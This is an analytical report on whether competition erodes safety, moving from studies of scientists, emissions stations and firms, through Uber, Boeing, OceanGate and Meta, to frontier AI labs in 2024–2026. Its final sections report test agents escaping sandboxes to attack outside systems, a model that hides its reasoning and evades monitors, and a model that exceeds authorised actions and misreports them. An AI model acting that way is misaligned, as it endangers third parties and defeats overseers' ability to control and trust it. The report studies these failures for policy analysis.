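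Scientists can expect more attention for studying some proteins than others, for instance because those proteins may matter for medicine. Hill and Stein estimated this expected attention by using facts available before a project began to predict how often other papers would cite the result. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

The promising proteins had about a 10% chance of attracting competing teams, compared with 6% for less promising ones. Scientists finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from collecting the data to depositing the result. The quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the 24th percentile.

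Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the structures, in case promising proteins were harder to work on, and the quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide range of proteins. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals, so they had less reason to fear a rival. They spent more time on promising proteins, whereas ordinary laboratories spent less. The quality of the groups' structures also fell for promising proteins, but by less, which suggests that competition caused about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviation gap.

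Structures that turned out to have been in a race were no worse than the rest, which fits less well with the other results. Hill and Stein argue that scientists hurry because they fear a rival, and that they often don't know whether one exists until the race is over.

They tested this explanation by surveying 309 structural biologists about how they would finish an imaginary project. Those told that the chance of a rival was above 90% planned to take 11 months, while those told it was below 10% planned to take 17. The higher chance of a rival cut planned time by about a third but lowered scores on a list of six quality checks by only 3.4%. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most other fields. People may describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the drop in checks may be an underestimate.

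The lower quality had practical consequences. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were too coarse for designing drugs, by one common standard. Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but they usually had to repeat the experiment, at a cost of about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5bn and $8.8bn. An AI company can also replace a rushed model with a better one, but that doesn't help people the first model has already harmed.

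Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. People may therefore rush even when a race is far from winner-takes-all.

### Garages that sell a pass

New York State fixes the price that private garages and other licensed stations charge for testing cars' emissions, so they can't compete on price. Most drivers want their car to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010.

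The pass rate rose by 0.07 percentage points for each additional station within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Because 93% of cars passed, only about 7,000 in every 100,000 failed, and one more rival nearby turned roughly 70 of those failures, or 1%, into passes. The effect was slightly larger after the researchers adjusted for the cars' age, mileage, model and neighbourhood.

New York's regulator audits the stations, sometimes undercover, but Bennett and colleagues had only the test records, so they inferred cheating from pass rates. Their best evidence comes from stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's. These stations had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Competition also made little difference to the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

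Ordinary stations had a good reason to please drivers, because a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year, and servicing and repairs on a single car could cost more than $2,000 a year. New stations, which had few regular customers, responded more leniently to competition than established ones did. xAI was in a similar position when it loosened Grok's rules, since Grok ranked far below ChatGPT, but a single company is weak evidence.

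Competition from nearby stations probably explains only part of the cheating. Earlier studies, mostly of an older test that was easier to manipulate, estimated that stations passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed.

The study also gives reason to worry about the White House accord, under which each AI company will choose its own auditor. A similar problem seems to have occurred in credit ratings, where bond issuers pay for their own ratings. Bennett and colleagues review research which found that ratings rose and became less accurate after a third agency entered the market.

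### Companies short of money

Competition can also reduce safety by cutting the profits that pay for it. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces with their owners' financial accounts from 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the following year rose by 5.6% of the average. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

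Bad management could cause both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons that had little to do with safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. In all three cases, higher cash flow reduced injuries. A one-standard-deviation increase reduced them by roughly 8–12%.

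Companies with higher injury rates were also worth less, so taking more precautions may well have been in the owners' interest. A company short of cash may skip precautions anyway, because it has to pay for them now and the benefits come later. It has even less reason to pay for precautions that protect only strangers.

*Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found a similar pattern in product recalls, which were more frequent and more severe at companies with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress. As in the research on executive pay, recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they also depend on how willing companies are to disclose faults, but companies in financial trouble are probably not unusually willing to do so.

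Lenders can add to the pressure. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain more say over how it spends money, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that this made workplaces less safe. Some of the studies that Cohn and Wardlaw review found more serious accidents at less profitable airlines, but other research has found little connection between airlines' profits and accidents.

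Markets may also reward carelessness by making careless companies more likely to survive. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive. Survival meant staying in operation, even under a new owner, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*.

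*Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020) points out that the data could not explain the result. Safety may have cost more than it saved, or companies with plenty of orders may have had both more injuries and better prospects.

None of this research on finances and survival measured competition. The findings also apply more directly to an AI start-up that is running out of money than to Anthropic, which has plenty of cash. But even a rich company can be short of computing chips, and a safety team may have to compete for them with the people training the next model.

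### When competition improves quality

Competition does improve quality in many markets. Supermarkets and car dealers with more competitors keep more goods in stock, according to studies that Bennett and colleagues review. A shopper who finds an empty shelf notices at once, suffers the inconvenience and can go to another shop. (Other studies in the same review found the opposite for factories and some other retailers, so even stock levels follow no general rule.)

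Keeping shelves stocked is very different from making products safe, but comparing the supermarkets with the scientists and garages helps to show when competition improves quality. The effect seems to depend on whether users can see the quality, whether they suffer when it is poor, and how much a company gains by being first.

| Case | Can users see the quality? | Who suffers if it is poor? | Reward for being first | Effect of competition on quality |
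|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket stock | Yes | The shopper | Small | Better |
| Protein structures | Yes, from published scores | Scientists who use the structure | Moderate | Worse |
| Emissions tests | Drivers see only whether they passed | People who breathe the air | None | Worse |
| Everyday faults in AI products | Often | Mostly the customer | Disputed | Probably better |
| Rare, catastrophic faults in AI | Seldom | Mostly outsiders | Disputed | Probably worse |

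Public information alone doesn't stop competition from reducing care. The protein scores were public, but scientists still rushed to be first. Better information would not have helped much with the emissions tests either, because a driver with a polluting car gains from a false pass. Publishing the results of AI safety tests will therefore do most good where customers themselves are at risk, or where a regulator or insurer acts on the results.

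Frontier AI companies meet the first two conditions fairly well for everyday faults in their products, so competition should push them to fix those faults, as in Tsoy's model of the travel agencies.

When faults are rare and catastrophic, a customer can't tell whether a company spent three months or three days looking for dangerous behaviour, and most of the victims would not be its customers.

It is harder to judge how much frontier AI companies gain by being first. Anthropic started late and has survived so far, but a late start could matter more as AI speeds up its own development, because a small lead might then keep growing. Companies may also hurry before anyone knows whether leads will grow this way, as the biologists did when they only expected a rival.

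## Who acted on warnings: four companies compared

Experiments and large data sets rarely reveal who in a company knew about a danger and what they did next. Official investigators and courts sometimes find out, because they can demand emails, test data and sworn testimony. Uber, Boeing, OceanGate and Meta, the four companies compared here, differ in who was in charge and how close their rivals were. At each company, an insider saw signs of trouble early.

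### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Dara Khosrowshahi had been chief executive for about six months. Uber had hired him to succeed Travis Kalanick, the co-founder who had expanded the company by defying taxi rules. Khosrowshahi inherited Kalanick's self-driving unit and its rivalry with Waymo, which had sued Uber for trade secret theft and settled five weeks before the crash.

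According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing.

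The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was coming. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so they had programmed it to wait one second before braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It gave the operator no alert during that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely, which was no longer possible. The car sounded an alarm, began to slow gently and hit the woman at 39 mph.

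The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency brake, which Uber had switched off because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. When testers later recreated the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy, the car either stopped in time or hit the dummy much more slowly.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and research the NTSB reviewed suggests they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable.

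Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It cut this to one after a new tablet made it easier to take notes on the car's behaviour, and it told investigators that the change let it run more cars. If each of two people misses a hazard one time in ten, and their lapses are unrelated, both miss it one time in a hundred. Two people may well distract each other, but each is also less likely to use a phone with a colleague in the car.

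Five days before Uber's fatal self-driving car crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, sent executives an 890-word warning (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February and that operators rarely lost their jobs over repeated infractions. He complained that the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles" (Fortune, 2018), and he wanted a second person back in every car (Leftlane News, 2018, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*).

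Gizmodo reported that Miller's email went to the head of the self-driving unit, its vice-president of software, and five lawyers and executives. Gizmodo did not name Khosrowshahi among the recipients. Five days is little time to reorganise a fleet, but Uber could have parked the cars while it decided what to do.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, the unit's managers had already caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. They fired nine and retrained the others, but still seldom checked the video from the cameras inside the cars. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

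The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and attributed the unit's own failings to an "inadequate safety culture". It also blamed Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian, who had taken drugs and crossed where she should not have. It did not list competition with Waymo as a cause. The unit's desire for more cars on the road is consistent with a race, but a company with no rival might also want more cars to collect data faster.

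There is a stronger case for blaming Uber's culture than its founder, because Kalanick had already left when the unit took the second person out of the cars. Khosrowshahi, a hired chief executive, was in charge both then and after the crash, and he was evidently able to change the unit's habits, but did so only after a death. Uber then put the second person back, set up an independent safety department and installed cameras that alert a supervisor when an operator looks away.

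### Boeing and the 737 MAX

No founder had run Boeing for generations. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive at the time of the 737 MAX crashes, had spent his whole career there. In 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet, the A320, and Boeing responded with the 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor reading.

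In 2012, a Boeing test pilot flying a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The company did not share the test result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the plane.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). AirInsight (2020) reported that the committee also found Boeing had inadequately addressed or dismissed its own staff's concerns about MCAS. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, but they based it on 18 months of hearings and internal documents.

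The effect of competition is easier to identify at Boeing than at Uber. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per plane if regulators required any. Questions about MCAS therefore threatened a selling point. JURIST lists production pressures among the committee's main findings, alongside a "culture of concealment".

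Airbus faced the same competitive pressure, but its new A320 had no comparable crashes. This is partly because the A320 stands higher off the ground and had more room for big engines. The rest of the difference may come from how each company treated bad news. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) covers both competitive pressure and changes in Boeing's culture after a merger, but their effects are hard to separate because both had been present at Boeing for 20 years.

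The Lion Air crash was itself a warning, this time to the FAA as well as Boeing. Boeing started work on a fix while the planes kept flying. After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX and Boeing's board removed Muilenburg. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States.

### OceanGate's Titan

Stockton Rush co-founded OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. He was the company's chief executive, chief pilot, board secretary and main investor. On 18 June 2023 he was piloting its submersible, Titan, when the carbon-fibre hull gave way, killing all five people on board.

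The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the deaths aboard OceanGate's Titan submersible preventable. Its long list of causes includes a poor design, a "toxic" workplace and a shortage of money, but not competition from other companies.

OceanGate had plenty of warning about Titan's hull. In July 2022, as the submersible neared the surface after its 80th dive, passengers heard a loud bang. OceanGate's sensors measured how far the hull bent under pressure and recorded the noises it made. After that dive, the hull bent differently, but the company missed the change because it plotted the readings against time instead of depth. The change in noise was clear without such analysis. The hull had gone quiet in 2021 and grew loud again in 2022, which was exactly the sign Rush had told people would reveal danger.

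An OceanGate contractor passed on the passengers' worries about the bang and raised her own about navigation. A director told her she had a "bad attitude" and no "explorer mindset", and the company sent her home before her contract ended.

The board did not restrain Rush, who controlled what it heard. One of its six members at the time of the accident was a retired Coast Guard rear admiral. A press release had presented him as an expert on regulation, but he told investigators he had repeatedly warned Rush that he was not one. He could not remember any director objecting to a plan at a meeting, and he still regarded Rush as a hero.

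OceanGate spent passengers' $250,000 fares as they came in, so it could not afford refunds if it cancelled. By 2023 it was asking employees to go without pay for a while, and Rush had lent it $1.85m in a year. The company left Titan outdoors through much of a Newfoundland winter after receiving a quote of $1,750 for a cover. It also hired a cheaper ship that had to tow the submersible, which made the hull very hard to inspect at sea.

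A company can face severe pressure to keep going even when it has no rivals. OceanGate's pressure came from customers who had already paid and investors who needed to see Titan working.

Rush's case also doesn't fit the idea that founders take risks because other people bear the losses. Limited liability protects an owner's savings, but Rush risked his life. In December 2018 he took Titan's first hull to 3,939 metres alone. Most likely, he believed in his design and had arranged the company so that nobody could talk him out of it.

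Titan's passengers formally accepted the danger by signing a waiver that mentioned death nine times. But the waiver stated that Titan had made "fewer than 90 dives", when the hull they were about to enter had made only 35. The other dives were made with an earlier hull, which had cracked.

### Meta and its young users

Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, but the company faces strong rivals. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the US government's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube competed with it for people's time.

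According to court documents, Meta's researchers found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. School districts suing the company alleged in a filing made public in 2025 that Meta then ended the project and kept the results to itself. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. This defence has some basis, since people who know they have given something up may report the improvement they expect, but it is a weaker reason for not running a better study.

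The other warning reached Zuckerberg, according to a lawsuit by Massachusetts. Staff had proposed a ban on Instagram filters that imitate plastic surgery, because experts thought they could harm young users. Zuckerberg rejected the ban in 2020, writing that people clearly wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. As in Miller's case at Uber, the people asking for caution had to supply the proof. Meta says it prohibits filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

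A group of states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026. They accused it of designing its platforms to addict children, misleading the public about safety and improperly collecting children's data, according to Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026). Current and former Meta researchers gave evidence, and a whistleblower said the company had concealed research showing harm to children, according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*.

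Meta settled on 26 August, before Zuckerberg had to testify and before the jury could decide. News reports gave different totals because the deal covered several lawsuits. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) explains that Meta would pay up to $18bn in all, including up to $16.7bn for the Oakland case. The full $18bn is about 40 days of Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta also agreed to limit how long children can use its platforms each day, restrict their use at night, and stop them from turning off certain safety settings without a parent's consent.

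Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026) reports that Meta denied wrongdoing as part of the settlement. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), so a court may yet rule on the facts. For now, the evidence about Meta is weaker than the evidence about the other three companies, where investigators reached their own findings. Scientists still disagree about how much social media harms the average teenager, while the causes of the deaths in Tempe and on the Titan are undisputed.

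Founder control may explain why nobody could overrule Zuckerberg on the filters. It explains less well the features designed to keep teenagers scrolling. TikTok had a hired chief executive, and more than a dozen states sued it over similar features in 2024. The new limits apply only to Meta, so a teenager who reaches the daily maximum on Instagram can open TikTok instead.

### What the comparison rules out

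| Company | Who was in charge | Rivalry | Who had a warning | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A hired chief executive, new to the job | Close, with Waymo | Heads of the self-driving unit | Went on testing with one person per car |
| Boeing | A career manager | Close, with Airbus | Test pilots and engineers, then the whole company after the first crash | Kept the design, and kept the planes flying after the first crash |
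| OceanGate | A founder whom nobody could overrule | No close rival identified as a cause | The founder | Went on diving |
| Meta | A founder with most of the votes | Close, with TikTok and YouTube | Researchers and, according to Massachusetts, the founder | Allegedly shelved the research; rejected the ban on filters |

Boeing ignored serious warnings with no founder in charge, and OceanGate did so with no close rival, so neither condition is necessary for a company to ignore warnings. A government that addressed only founders' voting power would have missed Boeing, and one that addressed only races between rivals would have missed OceanGate.

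Investigators blamed culture at Uber, Boeing and OceanGate. But almost any company's culture looks bad after a disaster, and the term can end up meaning little more than "the things that went wrong". The term is more useful when it refers to something an outsider could have checked beforehand. Uber's self-driving unit and OceanGate had very different leaders but shared one such fault. In each, the person in charge of safety was also in charge of getting the cars on the road or the submersible underwater.

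### The problem of choosing disasters

All four companies were chosen because something went wrong, so comparing them cannot show how often founders, rivals or bad habits lead to harm. That would require data on similar companies where nothing happened. Suppose founders ran half of the companies that suffered disasters. If founders also ran half of all similar companies, founder-run companies would be no more likely than the others to suffer one, but if founders ran only a tenth, their companies would be nine times as likely. The even split among these four companies is not evidence either way, because the cases were picked to include both kinds of leader.

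Warnings raise the same difficulty. Imagine a large company whose staff send 500 safety warnings a year, five of which come before serious harm. An investigator who starts from the harm will find a warning every time and wonder how anyone could have ignored it. But a manager who reads one of the 500 beforehand has only a 1% chance that it is one of those five, and a company that stopped work for every warning would release almost nothing.

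A fairer test of the managers is how much acting would have required of them at the time. Miller wanted Uber to restore a precaution it had dropped five months earlier. OceanGate already had the sensor readings and needed only to plot them differently. Both steps were small compared with the risk to life, and would have been sensible even if most such warnings were false. Acting would have been much more expensive for Boeing, because redesigning MCAS or training pilots in simulators could have cost it sales to Airbus. One would therefore expect competition to matter most in Boeing's case.

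### An engineer who said no

OceanGate is also a counterexample, because four years before the deaths it called off an expedition after an internal warning. In April 2019 Rush took three people to 3,760 metres in Titan's first hull. One of them, who owned a submersible, heard cracks like gunshots and wrote to Rush that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down. OceanGate's director of engineering thought the hull was flexing too much and refused to approve that summer's dives to the Titanic.

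Rush agreed to more tests. In May a pilot shone a torch behind the lining and found a crack about four feet (1.2 metres) long. The expedition did not go ahead. OceanGate told customers that its support ship had withdrawn but did not mention the crack, and in July Rush fired the engineer. After a pressure test that October, the company reduced the hull's depth limit to 3,000 metres, about 800 metres shallower than the wreck.

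Comparing one company at two points in time avoids some of the problems of comparing four companies. In 2019 and in 2023, OceanGate had the same founder, the same passive board and much the same business. By 2023 its latest director of engineering had left because he thought safety was slipping, and Rush had not replaced him. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the vacancy removed someone who might have blocked the dives. Money was also tighter in 2023 and the hull was new, and the account of the 2019 refusal comes mainly from the engineer who refused. His refusal held for one summer because Rush could still dismiss him.

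## What AI companies did when safety and release dates conflicted

OceanGate gave up a summer of dives because one engineer refused to approve them. Frontier AI companies have faced similar decisions with far more money at stake, and since 2024 they have sometimes chosen safety and sometimes the release date. OpenAI has shortened its safety tests to keep a launch date, and it has also shelved a model a few weeks before release. These decisions are better evidence of its priorities than anything its leaders have said about safety, though much of the detail comes from the companies themselves.

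### Tests that had to fit the launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could talk with users in real time, in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had set the launch date before running a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, which left staff about a week to do them. One of the newspaper's sources said OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

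Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned within days of GPT-4o's launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. He was criticizing OpenAI's priorities over the years, not a fault in GPT-4o, and no catastrophe followed. The episode is decent evidence that OpenAI put the release date ahead of safety, but it doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

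By April 2025, The Decoder was citing reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that some testers now got days, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI defended itself by pointing to automated testing. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for dangerous capabilities, explains that the company was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies to check the automated results.

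The length of a testing period is a poor measure of care, since a computer can repeat in a night what once took people weeks. But automated tests find only the problems somebody thought to test for, as OpenAI later learned from its long-running model, and a week leaves little time to discover the others.

### What happens to a promise when a rival is careless

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its own rules if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. According to Fortune (2025), critics focused on a shorter version of the clause,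 "we may adjust our requirements".

There is a good argument for such a clause when the danger is misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from an unguarded model elsewhere, strict filters on OpenAI's model annoy honest customers and protect hardly anyone. The argument doesn't work for a model that might do harm on its own, because each additional one is a new source of danger.

The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because the more reckless a rival is, the easier it is for a company to call its own added risk small. Suppose looser safeguards would raise the chance of OpenAI's own model causing a catastrophe from 1% to 3%, and that this risk is independent of the risk from a rival's model. If the rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, looser safeguards raise the total risk from 10.9% to 12.7%. If the rival's model has a 50% chance, they raise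 the total from 50.5% to 51.5%.

Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

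Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning made the founders' "better us than someone worse" argument part of company policy.

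An appendix sets out what Anthropic will still do, depending on what its rivals do. These promises apply to models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | OpenAI's 2025 policy | Anthropic's February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| The company is well ahead | Keep the required safeguards | Delay as long as necessary, but only while the lead is significant |
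| All close rivals can make a strong case that they are safe | Keep the required safeguards | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A close rival is careless | May loosen safeguards, but must stay stricter than the rival | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model when rivals know each other's capabilities. Anthropic has promised the least for this situation, though it keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons in every case. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contained the appendix.

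In Anthropic's defence, a promise to stop even if competitors continue may be worth little if everybody expects the company to abandon it under pressure, and dropping it openly is better than breaking it quietly during a launch. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise based on a forecast. This is the clearest case of competition changing a safety rule, because the company itself cites competition as the reason. The new wording does not show whether Anthropic has released any model that the old policy would have stopped.

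### Agents that nobody was watching

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing reached the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI had lost control of large groups of agents for weeks, according to *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. In September, outside researchers reported evidence that OpenAI's agents had also been behind an attack in May.

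Researchers at Anthropic at first saw the Hugging Face incident as proof that their own approach was safer. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had attacked outside companies too, because it and a testing partner had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) attributes Meta's case to a mistake by an outside testing company.

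OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had left out some training and testing in which models could use tools. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company added that the safeguards it already used for customers would probably have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but it had not applied them to its own experiments.

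Culture explains the incomplete monitoring at least as well as competition does. The researchers trusted the sandbox, much as NASA's engineers trusted a space shuttle O-ring that had always held. But monitoring also uses scarce computing power. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use, so a company competing to release models quickly had a reason not to monitor everything.

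OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests in which its stronger models use tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security barrier and staff cannot tell within another 30 minutes whether it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. By November the company thought it should train its most capable models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

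The new system faced a real test on 20 September, when an agent in training got past the barriers and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That was much faster than the weeks it had taken before. But if OpenAI classed the alert as one of the most serious, it was also about five times as long as the August rule gave staff to decide.

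### Astra's four weeks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then its next major model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level.

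OpenAI's framework says that in this case the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet a new set of security controls and let the rest continue. Arguably, it had by then specified the safeguards, so the duty to halt no longer applied. On a stricter reading, the duty still applied because OpenAI was still introducing them. The framework doesn't give an outside party the power to decide, so OpenAI relied on its own reading.

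After the Hugging Face incident, and before it slowed Astra's release, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had made a comparable choice in June, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks, and described the release as "deliberately more conservative".

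OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By the company's own tests, the extra work had helped. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident and run without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

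But a determined attacker can try more than once. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten tries would give a 59% chance of at least one success. On Sol, at least one of the ten would almost certainly have worked. OpenAI has further safeguards behind the refusals, so the chance of real harm is lower than these odds suggest.

Other results were worse than before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to. Mint adds that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI had given safety work several weeks and a lot of computing power, but it judged the overall risk acceptable and released Astra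 despite the decline in its ability to monitor the model.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what a user had authorised without asking, and had not always reported its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within a task's limits and keeping it from giving up too easily, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 was less "lazy" than earlier models, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" on the other measures.

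This case is the best evidence that a safety team at a frontier AI company can stop a product. The launch was only weeks away, and the new model had an improvement that customers would have liked. The company's annual developer conference was the next day, which made it an especially bad time to announce that the model had failed.

The delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI will give up business to protect people who aren't its customers. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did harms customers first, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix those faults. The delay was also easier to bear because OpenAI had other new models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and the company had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

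The politics of that week may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1. Three days earlier, OpenAI had paused training for the second time in three months, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Altman had just joined the calls for pacing, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Releasing a model that the company's own testers called deceptive would have looked dreadful then. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

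### How long the delays lasted and who paid

None of the delays with a known end was long.

| Decision | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in advanced training after the Hugging Face incident | Two weeks for some work; until 28 August for the largest run | "Great cost and delays" to research, with no sum given |
| Later release of GPT-6 Astra | Probably six weeks at most | Continuous monitoring, and checks that sometimes interrupt honest users |
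| Second training pause, from 25 September | OpenAI set no date for resuming | Not disclosed |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | About two and a half to seven weeks until a successor | A planned October launch |

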